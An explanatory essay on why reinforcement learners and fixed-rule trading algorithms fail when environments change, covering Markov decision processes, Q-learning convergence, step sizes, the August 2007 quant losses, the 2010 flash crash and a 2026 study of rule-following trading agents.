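# Fixed rewards and fixed rules in changing environments: why reinforcement learners and trading algorithms fail to adapt

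## What reinforcement learners and fixed-rule agents are, and what can change around them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error how to act. The agent receives a number after each action and comes to favour the actions that bring the largest total over time. Engineers use the method for traffic signals, inventory control, robots and recommender systems, and finance researchers use it to trade assets. A rule-based agent follows rules that a person wrote in advance and does not learn. For instance, it might buy when the price closes above its average of the past fifty days and sell when it closes below.

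A reinforcement learner starts work with a fixed reward, the rule that turns each outcome into a number, while a rule-based agent starts with the conditions in its rules already fixed. Either agent can do well for a time and then do badly once the environment changes, though for different reasons.

### The Markov decision process

The usual mathematical model of the learner's task is the Markov decision process, which has five parts:

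- a set of states, S, each a description of the situation the agent faces;
- a set of actions, A;
- transition probabilities, P(s′ | s, a), the chance that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s;
- a reward function, R, which gives the agent a number for what it did and what came of it;
- a discount factor, γ, at least 0 and below 1, which makes a reward k steps away count γᵏ times its face value.

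The word "Markov" refers to a condition on the transition probabilities: they depend on the present state and action, and on nothing earlier.

In a toy market, the price moves up or down by 1 each day. The state is yesterday's move. The agent can hold the asset for the day, which earns a reward equal to that day's move, or stay in cash, which earns 0. Each move has a 0.6 probability of being in the same direction as the previous day's. Holding after a rise therefore earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 a day on average, and holding after a fall loses 0.2.

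A policy, π, maps what the agent observes to what it does. The sensible policy here is to hold after a rise and stay in cash after a fall. The value of a state under a policy is the discounted sum of rewards that the agent can expect from that state onwards:

V^π(s) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ], starting in s and following π.

Many learners keep values for pairs of state and action instead. The optimal value Q∗(s, a) is what the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on:

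Q∗(s, a) = E[ r + γ max_b Q∗(s′, b) ],

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over the actions b available there. With γ = 0.9, holding after a rise is worth 1.12 and cash 0.92. After a fall, holding is worth 0.68 and cash 0.88. An agent with these four numbers needs nothing else, since in each state it can simply take the action with the larger one.

The agent starts without them, because it does not know the transition probabilities. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates the values from experience. After each step the agent corrects one entry in its table of value estimates:

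Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ].

The bracket holds the prediction error, the difference between the pair's value as estimated from this step and its current value in the table. The step size α is the fraction of that error the agent adds to its estimate. Suppose the table starts at zero and α is 0.1. The agent holds after a rise, the price rises again, and the estimate for that pair goes from 0 to 0.1. A second rise gives an error of 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.99 and an estimate of 0.199. Then the price falls, which gives an error of −1.199 and lowers the estimate to 0.079. Over many such steps, the estimate drifts up towards 1.12.

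### A rule is a policy without the table

A rule-based agent also has a policy. The rule "Hold if yesterday's return was above zero, otherwise stay in cash" gives the same actions in the toy market as the optimal table. The learner chooses by comparing two estimates it formed from experience, while the rule-based agent compares yesterday's return with zero, a threshold that a person chose, perhaps after studying years of prices.

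Padakandla (2020), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamically Varying Environments*, defines a stationary decision rule as a fixed function from states to actions. This definition covers both cases, as well as a trained agent whose operator switches off updates before putting it to work. That agent keeps its last table and acts on it from then on. Although its frozen policy was learned, it responds to a changed market exactly as a hand-written rule with the same choices would.

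### Stationarity, and why the proofs need it

An environment is stationary if its transition probabilities and payoffs stay the same over time. Padakandla lists stationarity and bounded rewards as the two assumptions behind the convergence of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Watkins and Dayan's (1992) proof for Q-learning, in *Q-Learning*, shows fairly clearly what the stationarity assumption does.

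They imagine each of the agent's past steps written on a card, with the state, the action, the reward, the next state and the step size used. The cards lie in a stack, with the latest on top and the agent's initial estimates on the bottom card. In a game played with this stack, a player who wants to take action a in state s goes down from the top to the first card that shows that pair, then tosses a coin that lands heads with probability equal to the card's step size. On heads, the player collects the card's reward, moves to its next state, and continues with only the cards beneath. On tails, the player throws the card away and searches further down. A player who reaches the bottom collects the initial estimate, and the game ends.

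The optimal values of the card game are exactly the Q-learner's current estimates, because the game's construction mirrors the update rule. As the stack grows, the game's transition probabilities and average rewards approach those of the real environment. The estimates therefore approach Q∗ with probability 1. The theorem also requires that the agent try every action in every state infinitely often, that it store its estimates in a table, and that its step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

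The second result depends on stationarity. The cards are fair samples of the real environment only if one environment produced them all. Suppose the toy market flips halfway through the stack, so that a rise now follows a rise, and a fall follows a fall, with probability 0.4. An average that weighs both halves equally puts the chance of a rise at 0.5 whatever happened the day before, which is wrong for both halves. Holding then appears to earn nothing on average in either state, yet in each half a trader with the right policy could have earned 0.1 a day on average.

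Classical algorithms are no longer guaranteed to learn optimal policies when the environment is not stationary, but a learner that keeps correcting its table may still follow a slow change tolerably well. Padakandla, Prabuchandran and Bhatnagar (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments*, therefore go too far when they conclude that without stationarity these algorithms "cannot help in learning optimal policies". Their more specific criticism of Q-learning is harder to dispute. Q-learning keeps a single set of values and has no way to monitor the environment, so after a change it overwrites what it had learned about the old conditions and has to start again if they return.

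### What stays fixed

Four things can stay fixed while the environment changes, and they limit the agent's ability to respond to very different degrees. If only the reward function is fixed, the agent still receives rewards and can learn which actions now earn them. With fixed learning settings, such as the step size and the amount of exploration (trying actions that do not currently look best), the agent can relearn, but at a pace chosen for a different environment. An agent with a frozen policy cannot respond until an operator retrains it, and one that follows hand-written thresholds cannot respond until their author rewrites them.

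### What can change

In *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2022) allow every component of the environment to depend on time: the states, actions, rewards, transitions, and the way observations arise from the underlying state.

Changes in transitions are the clearest case. In Padakandla's example, an agent sets the length of the green lights at a traffic junction, and the state is how full each lane is. When the inflow of cars changes with the time of day or because of an event in the city, different queues become likely after the same green light. The flip in the toy market is also a change in transitions. Payoffs can change while transitions stay the same, as when a broker raises its commission and the agent's reward includes costs. The available actions can also change, as when a regulator bans short selling or an exchange lists a new contract.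 *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces* (2026) treats changes in rewards and actions together because either can leave the learned policy and its value estimates suboptimal. Inputs can change even when the market does not, for example when a data supplier alters how it computes an index that the agent reads.

Other agents are another source of change, and an obvious one in markets. Khetarpal and colleagues point out that if all the other agents follow constant policies, an agent can average over their behaviour and treat them as part of a stationary environment. Once the others start to learn, those averages change. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about teammates and opponents, who can change the transitions an agent faces even when the environment itself stays the same.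 A trading rule that profits from slow competitors faces this kind of change when they speed up.

Whether the agent causes the change also matters. Khetarpal and colleagues call a change passive if it does not depend on the agent's actions and active if it does. A central bank's interest-rate decision is a passive change for a small trader. A large fund whose orders prompt rivals to trade differently faces active change, and it cannot learn from past prices how those rivals would have responded to a different strategy.

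Environments also differ in when they change. Padakandla describes a changing environment as a series of change points T₁, T₂, …, with one Markov decision process in force before T₁, another between T₁ and T₂, and so on. If T₁ never comes, the environment is stationary; at the other extreme, it changes at every step. Traders call the stretches between change points regimes. Gradual change needs a different description, commonly a speed limit under which a quantity f may move by at most C|t − t′| between times t and t′, for some constant C. Some limit of this kind is necessary because an environment that can change arbitrarily gives no consistent signal to learn from, as Khetarpal and colleagues note.

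*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey of agents that adapt by reading their recent history as input, also distinguishes changes by the evidence the agent has of them. An announced switch in rewards and a hidden regime that returns from time to time are both non-stationary, but success with one is poor evidence of success with the other. Similarly, in trading tests, an agent that copes with a published change in fees has not shown that it can recognise a market turning from persistence to reversal.

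Whether an environment counts as stationary also depends on what the state includes. If we add a flag to the toy market's state that reads "persistence" or "reversal", and specify the probability of moving between the two, the whole system is stationary again. More generally, Khetarpal and colleagues state that any process whose transitions and rewards vary with time is equivalent to a stationary one in which the agent cannot observe part of the state. This equivalence helps with theory, but in practice the agent still has to infer the flag from prices, and it has no past data on a regime that is occurring for the first time.

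### Noise, environmental volatility and price volatility

A run of bad results does not show that anything has changed. *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* (Pulcu and Browning, 2025) gives the example of a slow drive to work. A broken-down lorry and new road works may cause equally long delays, but the driver should take the same road tomorrow if the cause was the lorry and consider another if it was the road works.

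Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, give the distinction a simple form. Let xₜ be the true average payoff at time t and oₜ the payoff that the agent receives:

xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + a random change with variance v
oₜ = xₜ + random noise with variance s

The first variance, v, measures environmental volatility, or how fast the true average payoff changes. The second, s, measures noise around that average. A learner should give new outcomes more weight when v is high and less when s is high. Volatility and noise both make outcomes more variable, so the learner cannot distinguish them by the size of its surprises, but it can by the order of the outcomes. When the average payoff drifts, outcomes close together in time resemble each other, while noise weakens the resemblance.

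People find it hard to tell noise from real change. Pulcu and Browning had 70 participants choose repeatedly between two shapes with varying wins and losses, and changed the noise and the environmental volatility independently from block to block. Participants correctly gave recent outcomes more weight when volatility was high, but they did not consistently give them less weight when noise was high. When volatility was low, extra noise made them react more. An ideal statistical observer adjusted correctly to both. When the researchers made its internal estimates of noise and volatility coarser, it behaved much as the participants did, which suggests that people mistake some noise for change. That explanation depends on a model's fit, but the difficulty is evident in the participants' choices, and a trading algorithm faces it too.

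Price volatility, the standard deviation of an asset's returns, is different from environmental volatility. An asset that swings widely every day around a fixed average has high price volatility but no environmental volatility. In the toy market, the environment changes but price volatility doesn't. Up and down days are equally common in the long run both before and after the flip, so the standard deviation of the daily move stays at 1. A trader watching only price volatility would not notice that the best policy had reversed. When price volatility does change, that change is also a form of environmental volatility.

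### Stale estimates and stale rewards

After the flip, the old policy of holding after a rise loses 0.2 on each day that it holds. The reward function has not changed. An agent that holds still receives the day's move as its reward, which is still what the trader wants to earn. But the table is out of date, because it still values holding after a rise at 1.12, a number learned from the market before the flip. The agent's prediction error for that pair is evidence of this, since it used to average zero and now averages about −0.44. A learner that is still updating will eventually correct the table.

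Part of the confusion comes from notation. Many papers write the reward as R(s, a), averaged over the possible next states. Under that convention, the flip changes the "reward function" even though the designer's rule stays the same, because the average payoff of holding after a rise goes from 0.2 to −0.2.

In the reverse case, the market stays in its persistent regime, but the exchange introduces a charge of 0.3 for each day that a trader holds the asset. If the reward function subtracts the charge, this is an ordinary change in payoffs and the agent can learn to stay in cash. If the designer left charges out of the reward, the agent still receives 0.2 on average for each day it holds after a rise, while the account loses 0.1. Its estimates still predict its reward accurately, and its prediction errors still average zero, so more learning would only reinforce a policy that loses money. The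 reward has become a poor proxy, a measurable stand-in that no longer tracks the goal.

When people object that fixed rewards fail in changing conditions, they may have any of several faults in mind, only one of which lies in the reward. Conditions may move outside the range that the author of a hand-written rule tuned it for. A learner may revise its estimates too slowly or be unable to detect that a change has happened. A neural network may have lost much of its ability to learn anything new. Or the reward may no longer measure the goal.

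## Trading rules outside the conditions they were tuned to

### A range trader in a falling market

Suppose an asset's price has stayed between 97 and 101 for a year. A trader writes a rule that buys one unit when the price falls to 98, buys one more at each whole price below that, and sells everything when the price returns to 100. In a typical dip, the price falls to 98 and then returns to 100, so the rule buys one unit and earns 2.

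Then the price slides to 90 and stays there. The rule has bought one unit at each whole-number price from 98 down to 90, nine units at a total cost of 846. They are now worth 810. The loss of 36 cancels the profit from 18 ordinary round trips.

If the price falls m points below 98, the rule holds m + 1 units and its loss is

0 + 1 + 2 + … + m = m(m + 1)/2,

which grows roughly with the square of the slide. A slide to 82 goes twice as far below 98 as a slide to 90, but it costs 136, nearly four times as much. Each unit loses more as the price falls, and the rule keeps adding units.

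Buying more at lower prices made sense in the year the rule came from, because every dip ended in a recovery and a unit bought at 97 earned more than one bought at 98. The trader's record would have given no warning, because it contained only gains until the slide began.

The usual fix is a stop-loss, an instruction to sell once the price reaches a set level. With a stop-loss at 95, the rule buys its fourth unit there, sells all four at once and stays out of the market. It loses 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 and avoids the loss of 36. But if the price falls to 90 and then returns to 100, the trader misses the 54 that the original rule makes by selling nine units for 900. The trader could instead stop buying after the fourth unit and keep all four, which loses 26 if the price stays at 90 and makes 14 if it returns to 100.

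The choice depends on how likely a recovery is. Suppose that the price, once at 95, is certain to fall to 90, and then either returns to 100 with probability p or stays at 90. Without a stop, the rule makes 54p − 36(1 − p) on average, which is better than the certain loss of 6 with a stop whenever p is above one third. In the old range p was close to 1, but after a change point it may be close to 0. At 95 the trader has little evidence about which regime the market is in, and a rule fixed in advance acts the same way in both, with or without a stop.

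### August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, hedge funds that traded US shares by computer model suffered losses that they had calculated to be extremely improbable. Most were "market-neutral", meaning they bought some shares and sold others short (borrowed and sold them, to buy back later) in equal amounts, so that gains and losses from market-wide moves would roughly cancel out. *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) recounts press reports of losses of 5 to 30 percent for the month to date at some of the most consistently profitable hedge funds.

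Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' records, so they simulated a simple rule of the same family. Each day it sets the weight of every share by

ωᵢ(t) = −(1/N) [ Rᵢ(t−1) − Rₘ(t−1) ],

where Rᵢ(t−1) is share i's return on the previous day, Rₘ(t−1) is the average return of all N shares, and ωᵢ(t) is the amount to hold today. The rule buys yesterday's losers and sells yesterday's winners short, and the weights add up to zero. Suppose that there are only two shares and that one rose 1 percent yesterday while the other fell 1 percent. With $100 of capital, the rule holds $100 of the loser and is short $100 of the winner. If both moves reverse today, it makes $2. If both moves repeat, it loses $2.

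This contrarian rule therefore depends on relative price moves reversing within a day, much as the range trader depends on dips recovering. Like the range trader, it also adds to losing positions. If a share it bought yesterday falls sharply today, the rule tends to buy more of it tomorrow, because the share is now a bigger loser than before.

The rule's average simulated return fell from 1.38 percent a day in 1995 to 0.13 percent in 2007. These figures exclude trading costs, which would have been enormous in 1995 for a portfolio of nearly 4,800 stocks rebalanced every day. When a strategy's returns decline like this, its managers often borrow more to maintain the returns their investors expect. A fund with positions of twice its capital in 1998 would have needed positions of nearly eight times its capital in 2006 and nine times in 2007 to earn the same average return. Khandani and Lo therefore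 simulated the week in August both with the basic rule and with positions of eight times capital.

| Date in August 2007 | Positions of twice capital | Positions of eight times capital |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +0.50% | +2.01% |
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% |

The five daily returns sum to −0.43 percent for the basic rule and −1.72 percent for the leveraged one. A fund that kept all its positions until Friday's close had a poor but not disastrous week. Many managers had cut their positions by then, because they had lost about a quarter of their capital in three days or because their lenders required it. They took the losses and missed part of the rebound, like the range trader who sells at 95 before a recovery.

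Khandani and Lo think that forced selling caused the losses, more than any breakdown in the algorithms. The S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, rose on both Tuesday and Wednesday, so a general fall in the market cannot explain them. The rule lost most on medium-sized companies, which these funds favor because the largest companies' shares offer them too little profit and the smallest companies' shares are hard to trade in bulk. Friday's rebound also suggests that hurried selling had pushed prices down, since bad news about the companies would have had a more lasting effect. Khandani and Lo hypothesize that a large fund or a bank's trading desk liquidated a portfolio similar to those of other funds, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgage credit. That would have moved prices against the other funds, and some would then have sold to reduce their risk, moving prices further.

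If this is right, the signal behind these rules still worked, but the estimate of how much the portfolio could lose was wrong. Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer spoke at the time of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". When moves that are supposed to be nearly impossible happen on consecutive days, the model of returns is probably wrong. Khandani and Lo accept this criticism. A risk model fitted to past returns cannot allow for a mass liquidation if the past contains none, and they think a manager should not leave out such events when calling a strategy successful.

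Khandani and Lo also call their hypotheses tentative, and their evidence is indirect because it comes from one simple rule rather than the funds' trades. Their second paper, also called *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2011), used transaction data and complicated the earlier account. They found signs that funds had begun to unwind such portfolios in July and continued until the end of the year. A simple market-making strategy also lost money that week but made money before and after it. They infer that market makers withdrew capital from 8 August, leaving hurried sellers with fewer willing buyers than usual.

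### The sell program of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes, in what became known as the flash crash. The fall began in E-mini futures, electronically traded contracts whose value follows the S&P 500. Staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulate US futures and securities markets, described the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The commissions themselves took no view on the report. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the report at length and adds an analysis of trading records that identify the account behind each trade.

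At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. It used a program whose only target was to sell 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute. The program had no limit on price or time.

A volume target normally protects the seller. Heavy trading usually means many willing buyers, so the program sells more when it can do so without moving the price and slows down when the market is quiet. If the market trades 10,000 contracts a minute, a program set to 9 percent of volume sells 900 in the following minute and needs 83 minutes to sell 75,000. If the market trades 80,000 a minute, the program sells 7,200 and finishes in about ten minutes. On 6 May, volume per minute during the crash was nearly eight times what it had been earlier in the day.

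That volume came from high-frequency traders quickly reselling contracts, often to one another, rather than from many willing buyers, and every resale counted as volume. These traders are firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and hold little for even a few minutes. Themis Trading, a broker critical of such firms, cites the staff report's figure that these traders traded 140,000 contracts between 2:41 and 2:44, and blames this "hot potato" trading for the speed of the program's sales.

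The feedback is easy to put into a formula. Let B be the volume per minute that has nothing to do with the program, S(t) the number of contracts that the program sells in minute t, and k the number of times that each of those contracts changes hands within the minute. The next minute's sales are then

S(t+1) = 0.09 [ B + k S(t) ].

With B at 10,000 and k at 1, sales settle at about 990 a minute. They settle at about 1,640 with k at 5, and at 9,000 with k at 10. Above about 11, they never settle and grow every minute until the order is complete. This is a toy model, and nobody measured k on the day, but it shows that the same 9 percent rule can keep sales steady in one market and make them grow every minute in another.

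By 2:45:28 the E-mini had fallen 5.1 percent in just over 13 minutes, and the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day. The exchange's software then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied, then rose 6.4 percent over the next 23 minutes.

CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, objected to the importance this account gives the sell program. The 75,000 contracts were 1.3 percent of the day's volume. In the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, the program accounted for less than 5 percent of sales, and it sold more than half its contracts while the market was rising. CME Group also pointed out that bad economic news from Europe had unsettled the market well before 2:32, and that the program adapted to the market by design.

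Most of these figures are compatible with the staffs' account. If the program had sold 35,000 contracts by the low point, it sold the other 40,000 in the recovery. One might also expect the rule to produce a share below 5 percent when volume is rising fast, because its target is 9 percent of the previous minute's volume. If volume doubles from one minute to the next, that target is only 4.5 percent of the new volume. A share of all sales is also a poor measure of pressure on the price when many of the other sellers had bought their contracts a moment earlier. The program was a net seller throughout, so other traders had to end up holding what it sold. According to the staffs, it produced the largest daily change in any trader's E-mini position so far that year.

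Kirilenko and colleagues give more weight to the other algorithms. They conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. These traders often take the last few contracts available at the best price, just before the price moves. In calm markets, this does little more than speed up small price changes in both directions. When a large seller is already pushing prices one way, it adds to that pressure and raises costs for slower market makers, who then hold less inventory and can absorb less of the next large order. The researchers inferred this from observed patterns because they could not measure the cost to market makers directly. Their work is also not fully independent of the official account, which drew on an early version of it.

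Other causes may have contributed too. In *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) said there was no single culprit. In 2015, after the arrest of the futures trader Sarao, the CFTC said he had contributed to the disturbance, and CME Group said it might review its position (Fox Business, *CME Group Says It May Review Flash Crash Stance After Sarao Arrest*).

Researchers cannot rerun 6 May with a different program, but they can test different programs in a simulated market. In a study that HackerNoon reposted as *How Trading Algorithms Can Trigger Flash Crashes*, researchers changed only the program's target share of volume. A small share produced a limited crash and, within a certain range, a larger share produced a deeper one. That supports the view that the rule's setting mattered, at least in a market that behaves like the simulated one. A price limit would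 have been another safeguard, but it would have left the mutual fund company only partly hedged in a falling market, the same kind of tradeoff as the range trader's stop.

### Four rule-following agents in 2026

More recent evidence comes from agents built on language models. In *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026) studied four agents that traded mainly cryptocurrencies between February and August 2026. All four researchers work for Hygentra AI, which built the agents and intends to sell their services. Only 483 of the 2,627 closed positions in the study involved real orders, and the other 2,144 were simulated against live prices.

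A language model chose what to trade, in which direction, and where to place the stop and the profit target, within a framework that people had designed. Separate software carried out the trades. The agents could look up their past trades, but the company did not update the models' weights during the trial, so the agents did not learn as a reinforcement learner does. One agent followed price momentum, one followed trends, one traded when prices broke out of a range, and one bet on reversals.

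The agents mostly kept to their rules. Measured as percentages of entry prices, 97.5 percent of their total losses fell within their declared stops, and no agent widened its stop after a loss. The momentum agent followed its rules about as faithfully as the others but still lost an average of 0.043 percent per trade. When Naja and colleagues recalculated its results as if every stop had worked perfectly, the average loss was still 0.023 percent.

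An agent can follow rules that look good and still lose money if it wins too few of its trades. If its average win is W and its average loss is L, it breaks even when it wins a fraction L/(W + L) of its trades. The momentum agent needed to win 44.6 percent of the time and won 42.5 percent. Tighter discipline changes L a little, but it cannot make prices reach the profit target more often.

To find out which market conditions mattered, Naja and colleagues then labelled each day by Bitcoin's price volatility over the previous 30 days and by whether Bitcoin had risen or fallen over the previous week. Across the four agents, trades returned an average of −0.043 percent when volatility was low, +0.156 percent when it was medium and +0.183 percent when it was high. Trades in the direction of the recent trend returned slightly more than trades against it (+0.057 versus +0.041 percent), but the difference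 could easily be due to chance. The researchers conclude that volatility influenced the agents' performance but market direction did not.

The study's claim about market direction goes further than its data. Comparing trades with the trend and trades against it tests whether the agents chose the right side, but an agent could fail that test and still do worse in rising markets. Pooled by market direction alone, these agents' trades earned about +0.12 percent after a week of falling prices and −0.03 percent after a week of rising ones. The momentum agent's results differed by direction even after the researchers corrected for multiple testing. The reversal agent sold short in 76 percent of its trades, earned three times as much per trade in falling markets as in rising ones, and did best when price volatility was low.

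All four agents lost money in slowly rising markets, the most common condition in the trial. The researchers say that prices moved too little to reach the profit targets, so the agents hit their stops first. But low volatility alone would not make the agents more likely to hit their stops first. If a price is equally likely to take a small step up or down at every moment, the chance that it gains W before it loses L is L/(W + L). Smaller steps lengthen the wait but don't change that chance. A steady drift against the agents' positions would make them more likely to hit their stops first, and about 58 percent of their trades were short sales, which lose money when prices rise. The rise in prices may therefore explain part of the losses that the researchers attribute to low volatility.

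The trial also contained few conditions to compare. Price volatility was high on only 34 of 208 days, and Bitcoin had one large fall, of 29 percent, and one recovery. Many of the trades overlapped, so the 2,627 positions provide much less evidence than the same number of independent trades would.

From August 13 to 25, 2026, the agents' trading software could not carry out stops or profit targets because the company had deliberately changed a configuration setting while moving its infrastructure. Bitcoin rose 7.1 percent on one of those days and 7.3 percent on another, and back-office routines closed 30 positions in place of the agents' own exit rules. Without those trades, the breakout agent's small overall profit becomes a loss. Judging its exit rules by its total return would therefore credit them with profits it made while they were not working.

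### How similar rules spoil the market they depend on

Now suppose that a thousand traders use this rule instead of one, each with a stop at 95. While the range lasts, their trades help maintain it. Whenever the price dips to 98 or 97, a thousand buy orders meet the sellers, so the price recovers more dependably than before. This makes the range look safer, so the rule attracts more money.

One day a larger seller pushes the price to 95. Each of the thousand traders holds four units, so their stops put 4,000 units up for sale at once. If every 1,000 units sold lowers the price by 1, the price falls to 91 and the traders sell at an average of 93. Each loses 14, although each had calculated that the stop would limit the loss to 6. Anyone else with a stop at 94, 93 or 92 now has to sell.

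The traders would not have seen this risk by testing on past prices, because those prices come from a market without the crowd. Although the thousand traders together caused a good part of the fall, each is too small to affect the price alone and would reasonably treat the fall as coming from outside the market.

Khandani and Lo describe the same sequence among the funds of 2007. Quantitative managers find the same patterns in the same historical data and often build their portfolios with the same commercial software, so they arrive at similar positions without coordinating. Contrarian rules buy what others are selling, which smooths prices. The lower volatility makes the strategy look less risky, and managers use that to justify more borrowing. By the start of 2007, the funds in the two most relevant categories of one hedge-fund database managed over $160 billion.

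Khandani and Lo use a hypothetical example to show how little a strategy's quality matters when many funds share it and one has to sell out quickly. In the example, the funds buy every share with an odd identification number and sell short every share with an even one. The rule is meaningless, but the sale still makes all the other funds lose money, in proportion to its size and speed.

Their comparison with 1998 gives some support to the idea that crowding mattered. In August 1998 Russia defaulted on its debt, and the large hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed. Other funds also urgently needed cash, yet the simulated contrarian rule performed almost as usual. Khandani and Lo suggest that fewer firms then combined bond trading with share trading, less money followed share-trading rules of this type, and those who followed them borrowed less. The comparison cannot separate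 these three explanations. The cause of the rule's falling profits is also unclear, because competition increased in the same years that exchanges changed how they quoted prices and price volatility declined.

Even managers who see the danger have little reason to act on it alone. A fund that borrows less than its rivals reports lower returns in every quiet year and may lose its investors before the crisis arrives. When it does arrive, each fund is right to cut its positions, but the combined selling makes all their losses worse.

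Trading rules can interact badly even when they differ. On 6 May 2010, a slow program that sold in proportion to trading volume interacted with fast programs that generated volume, and each would have been fairly harmless without the other. A staff report on algorithmic trading (SEC, 2020) concluded that algorithms have made trading easier and cheaper across the market in normal conditions, but that some types may make periods of stress worse.

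### What trading halts can and cannot do

A trading halt temporarily stops trading in an asset, typically after its price has moved unusually far or fast. It interrupts the loop in which one program's sale triggers another's, and it gives people and slower programs time to detect that prices have become attractive. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend short pauses followed by an auction, in which the exchange collects buy and sell orders and matches them together, so nobody gains by trading a few milliseconds before everyone else.

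The five-second pause on 6 May is encouraging evidence. CME Group credits it with bringing in the buyers who started the recovery, though it was defending its own system, and the recovery might have begun at that price anyway. But after the pause, the market rose even as the sell program sold its remaining 40,000 or so contracts, more than it had sold before the pause. Buyers evidently existed but had not had time to arrive by 2:45.

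The pause covered only the E-mini, and many individual shares and funds kept falling after the futures had started to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels. Many of these trades came from small investors, some of whom had left stop-loss orders with their brokers. A stop-loss order triggers an attempt to sell once the price falls to a set level, but doesn't guarantee the sale price. With few buyers left, some orders could match only with "stub quotes", token offers as low as a penny. CME Group later asked regulators to abolish stub quotes and to require the same price limits and pauses in every US share and share-futures market.

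Trading halts triggered by sudden market-wide falls would have done little in August 2007, because the funds' losses built up over three days and the S&P 500 rose on the first two. A longer pause might have given some managers time to find new lenders or investors, but a fund that owed cash to its lenders would still have owed it when trading resumed.

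## Step size: how quickly a learner revises its estimates

The trading rules of 2007 and 2010 stayed the same until a person changed them or switched them off. A reinforcement learner corrects its value estimates after every step, so it can recover from a change without help. The speed of its recovery depends largely on its step size. A learner whose step size is too small keeps losing money long after its rewards have begun to reflect the new conditions, while one whose step size is too large keeps adjusting its estimates to random variation in its rewards, even when conditions haven't changed.

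### The average and the constant step

Suppose an agent only has to estimate what one action pays. After n rewards, the obvious estimate is their average,

Aₙ = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n.

The agent does not have to store every reward to compute this. The first n − 1 rewards add up to (n − 1)Aₙ₋₁, so

Aₙ = [ (n − 1)Aₙ₋₁ + rₙ ] / n = Aₙ₋₁ + (1/n)(rₙ − Aₙ₋₁).

The new estimate is the old estimate plus the step size times the prediction error. The step size here is 1/n, so the tenth reward moves the estimate by a tenth of the error and the thousandth moves it by a thousandth.

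An agent can instead use the same step size, α, every time. Writing out the repeated updates shows how much each past reward then counts:

Aₙ = αrₙ + α(1 − α)rₙ₋₁ + α(1 − α)²rₙ₋₂ + …

Each reward has 1 − α times the weight of the one after it. With α at 0.1, the latest 22 rewards carry 90 percent of the weight, and a reward from 100 trials ago has practically none. Traders call this calculation an exponential moving average.

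Suppose an action has given a reward of 1 on each of 1,000 trials and then starts to give 0, while the agent values an alternative at 0.6. If the agent averages all past rewards, its estimate after k zeros is 1,000/(1,000 + k), which first falls below 0.6 when k is 667. With a constant step size of 0.1, the estimate is 0.9ᵏ, which is 0.66 after four zeros and 0.59 after five, so the agent switches after five. If the alternative really yields 0.6, the averaging agent loses about 400 in reward before it switches, and the agent with the constant step size loses 3.

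The longer an action has been rewarded, the longer the averaging learner takes to abandon it after the rewards stop. It needs two zeros for every three earlier rewards, so after 10,000 good trials it would need 6,667 zeros. The learner with the constant step size needs five zeros in either case.

### What a fast response costs

The payoffs in that example had no noise. If rewards instead vary independently around a fixed average, with variance σ², a constant step size keeps the estimate moving forever. The estimate's variance is σ² times the sum of the squared weights, which is

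α² [ 1 + (1 − α)² + (1 − α)⁴ + … ] = α/(2 − α).

With a constant step size, the variance of a learner's estimate levels off at about 5 percent of the reward variance, σ², when the step size is 0.1, and at about 33 percent when it is 0.5. The average of n rewards has a variance of σ²/n. Even after a million trials, a learner with a step size of 0.1 is therefore only as precise as an average of 19 rewards, and one with a step size of 0.5 is only as precise as an average of three.

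In markets, noise is usually large compared with the payoff the agent is trying to estimate. In the toy market of the first section, holding after a rise earns 0.2 on average until the market flips and −0.2 afterwards, but each day's move is either +1 or −1. Suppose an agent estimates this average payoff directly and sees each day's move whether or not it holds the asset. An agent that learned only from the actions it took might abandon a good action after an unlucky run and never discover its mistake. The table shows how often the estimate has the wrong sign while the market stays the same, and how many days that follow a rise must pass after a flip before the estimate, on average, turns negative.

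| Step size | Wrong sign in an unchanged market | Days following a rise needed after a flip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% of the time | 2 |
| 0.1 | about 19% | 7 |
| 0.01 | about 0.2% | 69 |

Only about half of all days follow a rise, so it takes nearly 140 trading days, more than half a year, to get 69 of them. The agent that reacts within a few days will often leave a profitable market because of noise.

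### Why the proofs call for shrinking steps

In convergence proofs such as Watkins and Dayan's, the standard conditions on the step sizes are

α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … = ∞ and α₁² + α₂² + α₃² + … < ∞.

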